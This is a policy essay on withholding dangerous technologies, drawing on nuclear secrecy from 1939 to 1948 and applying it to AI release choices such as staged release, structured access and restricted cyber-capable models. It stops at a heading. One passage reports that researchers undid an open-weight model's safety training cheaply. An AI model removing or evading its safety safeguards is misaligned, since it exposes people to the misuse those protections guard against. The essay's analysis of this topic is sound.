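# Restraint in releasing dangerous technologies: the historical record and what it suggests for AI

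## What it means to hold back a technology and how to judge whether it worked

Restraint means withholding a discovery or product, delaying it, or limiting who gets it because of the harm it might do. Scientists, governments and companies have done this many times since 1939. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes how physicists in the United States kept measurements on nuclear fission out of the journals in 1940 for fear of what Nazi Germany might do with them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model only to eleven partners and about 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair the flaws first.

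"Restraint" can mean keeping knowledge secret or limiting who can use a technology, and the two can fail in different ways. The physicists hid facts from an enemy, which worked only as long as nobody outside their circle discovered them independently. Anthropic publicly described what its model could do but shared the model itself only with those it trusted.

These cases all involve dual-use technology, meaning technology useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Knowledge about such technology creates an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, classed AI as dual-use early on and suggested that the field consider assessing risks before publication, licensing access centrally and sharing some results selectively. The question of what to withhold has since become most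 pressing for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time.

### The forms of restraint

From the strictest to the loosest, the main options are these:

1. Not doing the work. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have developed slowly or not at all out of concern for safety or ethics, among them human cloning and geoengineering. Nobody can steal what nobody has made, though others remain free to make it.
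2. Doing the work and not publishing it. Trusted colleagues may still read the results.
3. Publishing late or in part. In 1946, as APS News (2024) reports, the US Army wanted to open up research withheld during the war, wherever national security allowed. Security researchers delay by habit: under coordinated disclosure they tell the maker of flawed software first and the public later, so that the maker can prepare a fix.
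4. Giving it to vetted users. The owner checks who is asking and why, and can turn people away.
5. Licensing its export. A government lets the technology circulate at home and decides what may go abroad and on what terms. In 1974, as Carl Robichaud recounts in Asterisk, a "trigger list" set out which nuclear items exporters could sell only under international safeguards.
6. Releasing it with safeguards. Everyone gets it, with protections built in, such as an AI model's refusal of dangerous requests.

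The order is rough. A strict export ban may bind tighter than a vetting scheme that approves nearly every applicant.

Staged release moves down this list over time, giving access to more people or adding capability in steps. Checks between the steps distinguish it from a release that is merely slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes staged release to a growing audience. Developers can also release more capable versions in stages, as OpenAI did when it released its language model GPT-2 in four increasing sizes over nine months of 2019. Solaiman (2023) uses that example to define the method in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The time between stages is for watching what malicious users do and studying possible harms, and Solaiman says such research takes weeks, months or sometimes years. *Risk Sources and Risk Management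 Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives another reason to go slowly: a flaw does less damage while few people have the system.

Structured access means letting people use a system through a controlled service without giving them a copy of it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which set out the idea for AI, compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. It needs both use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering the system or building another one to get around the use controls. The idea is older than its application to AI. For example, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen each order and refuse dangerous ones, and the customer never handles the machine.

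Being allowed to use a technology is also different from being able to use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates whether a component is available from whether people have the resources and skill to use it. A model may be free to download but need computers that few people own, in which case cost limits access whether or not anyone meant it to.

### Ideas, recipes, materials and tools

How long restraint can last depends a good deal on what sort of thing someone is holding back.

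An idea, in the sense of the bare knowledge that something is possible, can spread without being stolen. Outsiders working on the same problem can independently find what someone else has withheld, which is called rediscovery. Weart relates that in early 1939, groups in Paris and New York independently found that splitting uranium atoms releases neutrons.

A recipe (a blueprint, a laboratory protocol, program code) has more detail in it, so rediscovering it usually takes longer, but copying it takes no time. As Shevlane points out, whoever shares such information cannot revoke it or stop the recipient from passing it on. No level of disclosure permits only the good uses, either. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users could either get no text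 or find substitute code online and use the model in full.

Materials are easier to guard than knowledge, because inspectors can count them and a supplier who gives some away has less left. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons escaped secrecy quickly, while highly enriched uranium and plutonium remained the limiting factor. These materials come from particular kinds of plant, which inspectors can watch. Control can still fail through theft, smuggling, or a government's decision to build its own plant. Robichaud gives the limits on material some credit, but argues that only nine countries have the bomb mainly because most of the others weighed the costs and decided against it.

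People can use a working tool without understanding how it works, which makes it more useful and more worrying than a recipe. Even a tool kept on its owner's servers can leak through a stolen copy, a shared password or an approved user with bad aims. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by hosting the model itself, and Solaiman records that the model leaked 12 days later.

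An AI model is both a tool and a file, which makes it awkward to hold back. The file holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it alone hosts a model: monitor use, limit how fast people use it, cut someone off, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse, and shut the model down. The developer has none of these powers over downloaded copies. Websites that host models can delete them, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* deters many casual misusers but not a determined person who can find another copy. Users can also remove built-in safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training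 of a large open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing. Other researchers did something similar to a closed model through its developer's customization service, but that developer could detect the attempt and cut off access.

### Reasons given and reasons held

The plainest reason to hold back a technology is to deny it to an enemy. During the Second World War, TIME reported that all US scientific publications had come under "voluntary censorship" to keep the enemy from reading anything of even indirect military significance. A second reason is to prevent accidents, in which a careless user or an untested product causes harm that nobody intended. A third, which Anthropic cited in 2026, is to give defenders time. This reason assumes that the dangerous capability will spread and that delay helps only if someone uses the time to fix things.

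A developer has a motive to release less if it wants to avoid blame, whatever it believes about the danger, though people rarely say that this is their reason. Solaiman observes that it is unclear who should answer for the harm an AI system does, and that more open systems reach more people and so have more chances to do harm. Holding back can also give an advantage. Companies keep code and training details from competitors, and an intelligence agency that knows of a weakness in other people's software has a reason to keep it secret, because the agency can exploit it only until the maker finds out and repairs it.

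The stated reasons for holding back a technology can differ from the actual ones, and often several reasons are true at once. OpenAI offered its model GPT-3 in 2020 only through a controlled service, citing the danger of mass-produced disinformation. Shevlane accepts that this concern was real but says commercial factors also played a part. Selling access query by query is both a business model and a safety measure, so outsiders can't tell from the arrangement which motive led to it. An essay on nuclear secrecy in the Los Angeles Review of Books is harsher about the politicians and soldiers of the early Cold War, for whom secrets "conferred power and control" as well as protection.

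Suspicion about someone's motives for holding back a technology can also be mistaken. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. He wanted some control over a dangerous idea, but Weart reports that leading British physicists suspected he wanted money.

Motives matter because a firm that withholds a product for profit will probably release it when the market changes. Its restraint is also weak evidence that fear of harm alone can hold anyone back.

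### Why success is hard to judge

Restraint succeeds if it prevents enough harm to justify its drawbacks. Judging this requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the restraint, which we can't observe. AI policy faces the same problem in estimating marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The report calls this complex to estimate, and warns that many small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

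Judgments about whether restraint worked can change, as the measurements that American physicists withheld in 1940 show. One of them indicated that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists concluded from an experiment in January 1941 that it would not, and their program turned to a much scarcer material. Weart thought that publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that Germany's decision to give up graphite was rational, not just an experimental blunder, because the graphite it could get was too impure to use. If they are right, the American silence probably mattered less than Weart thought. It may still have mattered, because a published success might have led German scientists to look for purer graphite.

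Old forecasts are an unreliable guide to what would have happened without restraint. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Treaties, export controls and security guarantees may explain some of the gap, but some of it may only reflect bad forecasting. Forecasters also erred in the other direction. Robichaud recalls in Asterisk that a 1949 US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one within months.

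The historical record may omit some successes, because a secret that was kept completely could still be unknown to historians, while one that got out usually left a trail. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control much more than proposed technologies that nobody built. For example, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. Maas regards the documented cases as a low estimate of how often restraint happens and thinks that people are too pessimistic about it as a result.

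A list of restraint cases has its own bias, because anyone looking for abandoned technologies will also find some that were too expensive or did not work. Maas's survey includes early electric cars, which Maas says declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries are an obvious rival explanation. Maas concedes that the exact reasons are often hard to determine. A count that mixes fear of harm with cost, bureaucratic infighting and changes of fashion is therefore a poor guide to how often fear of harm was enough to stop a technology.

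The harm from restraint is also hard to measure, because we can't observe what would have happened without it. Grace notes that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. We don't know how many of them an earlier vaccine would have saved, because we don't know when trials would have produced one that worked. The possible losses from withholding open-weight models include independent safety research and versions for languages that large companies neglect.

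### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorists can identify the conditions under which withholding should help. One is the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more once it is public. Theorists can work out the consequences either way, but they need evidence from outside the theory to learn which side benefits more in a given case.

Archives and case reports are the best evidence on motives and timing, because letters and minutes show who knew what and when. They are weak evidence of effects unless the other side's papers also survive. Park and colleagues could challenge the graphite story because they had German wartime reports, 13 of which they translated.

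Experiments can supply the comparison that history lacks. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people perform a task using an AI model with how well they perform it using a baseline such as the internet alone. Other researchers ask outsiders to reconstruct a withheld result. The comparison is clean, but the tasks are safe substitutes for dangerous ones, and the participants are unlikely to be as patient or as well funded as a hostile state.

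Statistics help when there are many similar decisions to study, as there are with secrecy orders. Under these orders, the US government forbids an inventor to disclose a patent application and withholds the patent. Researchers can estimate the orders' average effect if they find comparable inventions that were not placed under one. But they can't learn much from an average about a single catastrophe, which is often what people who withhold a technology are worried about.

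Researchers can observe deployed systems to learn what users and attackers actually do, including things no one planned for, such as the Stable Diffusion leak. But they usually can't see what would have happened if the firm had released the same product differently, and much of their information comes from the firm whose decision they are judging.

Lessons from uranium or software flaws apply to AI only if the cases are alike in the ways that affect restraint. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas names three features that seem to have helped earlier restraint: a long development path with nothing profitable along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Maas finds all three weaker or absent in AI. Comparing cases can reveal such differences, but there are too few cases to show how much the differences matter.

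## Theory: when withholding should reduce harm

Whether withholding a technology reduces harm depends on how much attackers would gain from its release and how much everyone else would lose without it. We can use theory to identify the facts that would settle a given case, but not to determine either amount.

### How true information does harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can cause harm. Four of his categories matter most for restraint.

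Information can be dangerous because of its specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon (a data hazard), or because of a general idea, even without the details (an idea hazard). The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared team needs, and a demonstration that something works can persuade rivals that it is worth trying. Withholding the details does not remove the idea hazard. Anthropic accepted that hazard when it publicized what its restricted model could do.

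An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. An adversary has to search through many possible ways to do harm to find the ones that work. An expert who publicly worries about one of them shortens that search, so publishing facts can do harm even if they are already on the internet. Trying to keep something secret can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the information is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

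A signalling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person who takes it. Serious researchers may avoid subjects that attract cranks in order to protect their reputations, which leaves real dangers unstudied. Restraint can also send unwanted signals, as Szilard found when colleagues thought his secret patent was an attempt to make money.

Bostrom also describes a case for not doing the research at all. Suppose a country is far ahead in weapons technology but can't keep its secrets well enough to stay more than about one generation ahead of its rivals. If it invents faster, its rivals also advance faster, so its lead stays the same while both sides' weapons become more dangerous. Such a country might do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an adequate lead.

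This is not a general argument for secrecy. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these hazards are, and he thought that in many cases it is best to ignore them because the benefits of information are so large.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The term "offense-defense balance" comes from military studies, where it refers to how much each side must invest to win (*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025). *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) applied the idea to individual pieces of knowledge and described the factors that shift the balance.

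How much publication helps attackers depends first on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. If they would, publication adds little. Shevlane and Dafoe reject one popular version of this argument, that another research group will soon publish the same thing anyway. If every group reasoned this way, all would publish. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

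Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything needed to cause harm, while others are useless without a lot of money and further expertise. Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on which part of an AI project is published. A new scientific insight helps people who are nearly experts already, program code helps those with less skill, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one. A developer who publishes a paper but withholds the model still helps the more capable attackers.

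The same two considerations apply to defenders, who may already know of the danger or may be unable to act on a warning. Three more apply to them alone:

- How many additional people will work on a solution once they know about the problem?
- Does a good solution exist? A superficial change may remove one weakness, while another is part of how the system works.
- How quickly and cheaply can the solution spread? A website's owner can fix it for everyone at once, but a new lock has to go into every door.

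Software flaws do well on all of these, which is the argument for coordinated disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less.

Defenders in other fields seem to gain less from publication. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its rooms. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Defenders gain even less in nuclear engineering, since the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters.

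Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI would often resemble the locks more than the software. AI can imitate people, so its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice on a phone call. People rely on recognizing each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Automatic detection helps only partly, because attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and checking every call would require surveillance and produce false alarms. The defenders were often large technology companies, which could probably have made the relevant discoveries without reading anyone else's publications. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

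That conclusion covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out accidents and the ordinary benefits of science, and those benefits might justify publishing something that is bad for security. It also dates from a time when the main worry was fake text and speech. By 2026 people also worried about models that find software flaws. Those flaws can be patched, but an attacker with the model can then look for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as uncertain whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more. One disadvantage it lists for defenders is that they can't easily use AI tools in critical systems without standard ways to check the tools' quality, while attackers have no such constraint.

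### How long a secret lasts

If outsiders will eventually rediscover a secret, withholding it can only delay them. To estimate the delay, suppose they rediscover it at a constant rate of r times a year. In a very short time dt, the chance of rediscovery is r × dt, so the chance that the secret survives is 1 − r × dt. Multiplying these chances together over T years gives a survival probability of e^(−rT).

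Now suppose that defenders need six months to make a repair, so T = 0.5.

| Rediscovery rate (r, per year) | Average life of the secret | Chance it survives six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 90% |
| 1 | 1 year | 61% |
| 4 | 3 months | 14% |

Six months of silence nearly always works in the first row and usually fails in the last. The number of outside teams also matters, because their independent rates add up. With one team at a rate of 0.2, the secret has a 90% chance of lasting six months, but with ten such teams the combined rate is 2 and the chance falls to 37%.

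The model makes several assumptions:

- The rate is constant, so a secret that has lasted five years is as safe as a new one. This is doubtful where tools are improving quickly. If r rises over time, long delays are worth less than the formula suggests.
- Outsiders work independently. In reality one new method or published hint could help all of them at once.
- Nobody outside knows the secret at the start, and nobody leaks or steals it later, unless r includes those routes.
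- Rediscovery is all or nothing, and every rediscovery is harmful. If most of the people who might find the secret are harmless, the relevant rate is lower.
- Withholding does not itself change r, although an attention hazard could raise it.

The value of r has to come from evidence, such as measured rediscovery rates for software flaws.

Repair times are also unpredictable. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer that gives a system to selected defenders for a fixed period before releasing it to everyone. If defenders finish at a rate of m a year and adversaries find a substitute at a rate of r, the chance that defenders finish first, within a window of T years, is m/(m + r) × (1 − e^(−(m + r)T)). In one example, defenders need two years on average (m = 0.5), adversaries need three months (r = 4), and the window lasts a year. Defenders then succeed about 11% of the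 time, and an unlimited window would barely raise that figure, because adversaries would still usually find a substitute first.

Withholding also delays defenders who are not given access. In Commey's model, a sophisticated adversary might steal the system, copy it through its public service or use a foreign equivalent, while a small organization with software to protect often lacks these options. If the system is equally useful to both sides, and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, immediate release raises adversaries' chance of having the capability a year later by 82 percentage points and defenders' by only 22. If the rates are swapped, release helps defenders more. Withholding works best against casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get the capability and so gain nearly the full benefit of a release. Commey's numbers are illustrative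 and do not settle the present case for open-weight AI.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more optimistic about a head start. In their model, an attacker has to find a flaw and write code to exploit it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and send out a patch, and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides a better AI model speeds up most of these steps but does not make users install patches sooner. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the model in Project Glasswing, the simulated frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. Giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks early brought it back to 0.27. Withholding the model from everyone would not have given defenders this advantage.

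The 24-week figure is fragile. Landolt and colleagues based the models' skills on estimates from five experts simulated with GPT-5.1, and chose the penalty for delay themselves. They also assume that attackers can't get an equivalent model before the window closes, which amounts to setting r at zero. Commey's example shows how much that assumption matters.

### When one release is enough

The survival formula assumes that outsiders have not yet made the discovery. A different problem arises when several groups already have it and each decides whether to release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that a harmful release is then likely even if everyone means well.

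Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and each of N groups has a probability p of misjudging it as safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If each group has a 10% chance of error, that is about 65% for ten groups and 88% for 20. The most optimistic group decides the outcome, even if the average judgment is excellent. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and one landowner who thought a few could do little harm was enough to introduce them.

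The chance of a release is 65% if AI companies make mistakes independently. But they read the same research and watch each other, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If they all made exactly the same ones, the chance would fall to 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy:

1. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning. This may not produce agreement, and sometimes the evidence is the very thing they are afraid to spread.
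2. Each group can correct its own estimate. A group that is about to release something should ask what it would believe if it knew that every other group had decided against it, because only then does its choice matter. In the paper's simplest example, groups should demand a clearly positive estimate before acting, and the bar roughly doubles when there are four groups instead of two.
3. Each group can keep its opinion but defer in its actions, to a law, an existing institution or a majority vote. If ten groups with independent 10% error rates vote, the chance that six or more are wrong is about 1 in 7,000.

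The vote is that reliable only because the errors are independent. If the groups share a mistaken belief, voting entrenches it. The result also depends on who votes. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, some people can't take an action because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among companies that have built a dangerous system would leave out those who thought it too dangerous to build.

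A rule against acting alone would also have stopped some people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought nobody should. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, when people deferred too much to authority. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else.

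If any one of ten reviewers can block a useful publication, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that someone blocks it is again 65%. Giving every reviewer a veto therefore does not solve the problem. Wrongly blocking a publication may still be the better error when release is irreversible, since reviewers can reconsider a refusal later.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can slow defense. People can't repair a weakness they don't know about, and a few chosen partners may not cover everything that needs protection. Commey notes that independent maintainers look after different programs, languages and settings, which one large defender would not reach by repeating its own work.

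Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argues that developers can fool themselves about the safety of an AI system more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on what it can do. Outsiders are less likely to share the group's assumptions, and may care more about public safety than about the product. If so, excluding them harms a project's safety work more than the rest of its research. Secrecy also gives governments and the public less time to prepare for the system's abilities.

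A third drawback of secrecy is that it can concentrate power. If only one company or government understands an advanced technology, it may keep most of the benefits and decide how others may use it. People who control secrets also gain status from them, so they have a reason to exaggerate the danger of disclosure. In the 2011 paper, Bostrom warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

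Openness can also make a race more dangerous. Suppose a leading AI developer needs six more months to make a finished system safe. If its rivals have the same methods and code, the developer can't pause without losing the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. The survival formula applies here too, with r as the rate at which rivals catch up, and publishing code raises r.

Bostrom therefore treats openness as several separate choices. Sharing safety techniques looks clearly good as long as it does not reveal too much else, and openness about a project's goals and governance is generally welcome. Sharing code and scientific methods becomes more dangerous as AI approaches the point where a pause might be needed. A developer could publish freely at first and restrict publication later, but then its early openness would not assure anyone that it would share the benefits of advanced AI.

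## Archives: how nuclear research was withheld from 1939 on

Physicists began trying to keep nuclear research secret in February 1939, more than three years before the US Army took charge of building an atomic bomb. Many of their letters and telegrams survive, along with government files and notes from Soviet intelligence archives, so historians can compare what one side hid with what the other learned.

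### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

Leo Szilard proposed secrecy before anyone had discovered nuclear fission. Weart writes that in 1935 Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Szilard expected most people to think this premature until it was too late.

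News of fission reached Leo Szilard in New York in January 1939. A neutron, one of the particles in an atomic nucleus, could split a uranium nucleus, and if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the subject quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later said that both men wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

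In early February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was likely to make the same measurements. He suggested that perhaps nobody should publish on the subject, and promised to cable if the Americans decided anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that his laboratory was working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

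That month German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and the Americans began to organize. Fermi still disliked secrecy but agreed to accept the majority's view, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review*, which printed nearly all important American physics papers, to delay the papers the group had just submitted. At the end of March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a full proposal. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that publication would do no harm. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington that was also studying fission. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went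 along with the attempt.

Joliot's group replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and soon afterwards Joliot cabled that he wanted to publish. Weart pieced together the reasons from the group's later accounts:

- Joliot believed in open, international science.
- The group expected fission to power industry long before it could make a bomb, and needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for that work.
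- They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.
- They thought that copies of the papers would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
- An American news service had reported, wrongly, that the Washington group had already published the crucial result.

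In April the journal *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, and many physicists concluded that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them decided to warn the British government, and others wrote to the German education ministry and War Office. Official research programs followed in both countries. Weart judges that Szilard's scheme came very close to success and that its failure was a disaster. A pact might at least have bought some time, because only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, though the French mistakenly thought laboratories everywhere were working on the problem.

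### How American physicists censored themselves

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. The US government's uranium committee took no interest in censorship. At one of its meetings in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

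Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own about nuclear reactors, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. He recognized that silence harms a young scientist more than a famous one, and proposed extra pay to compensate. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement Fermi had made with Anderson, which showed that graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi "really lost his temper", Szilard recalled, but Columbia's senior physicist, George Pegram, decided in favor of secrecy.

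In *Security Classification of Information*, a history of US classification, Quist agrees with Weart that this result might have changed the German program, although Germany may not have had graphite pure enough to use it. Withholding the result also kept it from scientists in friendly countries. French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to heavy water, the scarce alternative to graphite, and the British followed their lead.

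In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way. In June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, reporting their discovery of neptunium, whose formation was the first step in the process Turner had predicted. British scientists were so alarmed that, according to Quist, they had their embassy protest. Self-censorship depends on authors recognizing that their work is dangerous, and McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection with fission.

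The protest helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin. He had recently joined a committee of the National Research Council, where he argued for censorship and became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before publishing them. His group circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones, and gave the rest only to a limited number of researchers. When the withheld papers eventually appeared, they would carry their original dates and their authors would be publicly thanked. Within weeks the scheme covered all American fission research, though no law required it and the government took no part. Berkeley scientists discovered plutonium that December and sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war, as a review in Inference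 (2021) notes.

Breit offered authors much the same terms as Weisskopf had offered the French. But by June 1940 France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence, who led physics at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit also had the backing of a respectable committee and needed agreement in only one country, where a few editors controlled what physicists could publish.

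Withholding nuclear research also drew attention to it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume. A profile in Scientific Russia presents this as a brilliant deduction, and it is a clear example of an attention hazard. The letter's effect is less clear. According to the Wilson Center, which has published documents from the Soviet project, Stalin started a small program in late 1942 or early 1943 after prompting from both his own scientists and intelligence reports about the Anglo-American work, so the intelligence might have been enough without Flerov's letter.

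### Secrecy inside the bomb project

The Manhattan Project, the US Army's program to build the bomb, became known for compartmentalization, the rule that people may learn only what they need for their own task. Quist found that civilian scientists running a new defense research committee had introduced the rule in 1940 to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, enforced it more strictly. He said in 1954 that if the leading scientists had known about the whole project, they would also have neglected their own jobs for more interesting problems. His deputy later said that a high degree of secrecy was essential to keep outsiders from interfering with such a command.

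The rule slowed the work. Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that it had stopped American scientists from realizing in 1940 that a uranium bomb was practical. British scientists, who could discuss the whole problem, worked this out and told the US government in mid-1941. Szilard thought that without the delay the United States would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. This is a large claim, and Szilard was a public critic of Groves, but Quist also concludes that secrecy probably delayed the American effort significantly. He blames the chairman of the uranium committee, who failed to circulate a draft of the British findings, and Breit, who was secretive about his own part of the research.

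Secrecy may also have made the work more dangerous. The chemist Harold Urey testified that staff at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned of the risk of an accidental chain reaction only because a scientist from the Los Alamos laboratory happened to visit. But a former employee told Quist that the staff already knew of the risk and had designed their equipment to avoid it.

In late 1945 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, said he thought every physicist in the country had known a year earlier what the laboratory was doing. He said they had kept quiet out of patriotism. A government yearbook on minerals also reported that physics laboratories had used most of the 1943 uranium supply for energy research. But the public learned of the project only when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

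### Why the government published its own account

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government released a history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) contrasts the book's two opening statements in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*. Smyth wrote that citizens need information to decide policy wisely. Groves wrote that the book contained everything the public could safely know, and threatened Espionage Act prosecution for anyone who disclosed more.

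Groves wanted an account of the project published because thousands of people were about to leave it and needed to know what they could say. He also had Smyth name more of them in it because he feared that people who felt overlooked would reveal secrets while claiming credit. Some officials expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the contents anyway, according to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Smyth later found it curious that he and Groves had reached the same conclusion for opposite reasons.

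Groves and Smyth allowed basic nuclear physics to be published but cut most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. Groves argued that outsiders were less likely to rediscover the omitted work because an ordinary scientist could not do it without supplies that were hard to get. As a result, only two paragraphs covered the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, which had used a fifth of the project's resources.

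The Soviet project used the report anyway, as a checklist of problems and a textbook for thousands of engineers. Groves's critics had warned that the general outline of a successful program would save a rival time, even without the technical details he guarded. In Bostrom's terms, Groves worried about data hazards and his critics about idea hazards. The historian Michael Gordin, whom the espionage essay quotes, thinks the critics "were more right than wrong".

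Some scientists wanted to show that secrecy was pointless. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, used the Smyth Report and prewar papers to write a book with a chapter on how the bomb worked. They agreed to show the manuscript to the War Department, which had never reviewed private work of this kind. Norris Bradbury, who then ran Los Alamos, pointed out that the censors could not object to particular sentences without revealing which guesses were right, and recommended that they make no comment. But Groves insisted on cutting the section on bomb design. An official accused the researchers of having seen secret reports, and they replied that one suspicious figure came from the *New York Times* and one suspicious word from a dictionary.

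They gave in, and the book came out in late 1948 without the section. By then it seemed out of date, and between 30 and 40 copies of the original material were already in circulation. If they had published it without asking, they would probably have faced no penalty.

### Restricted Data

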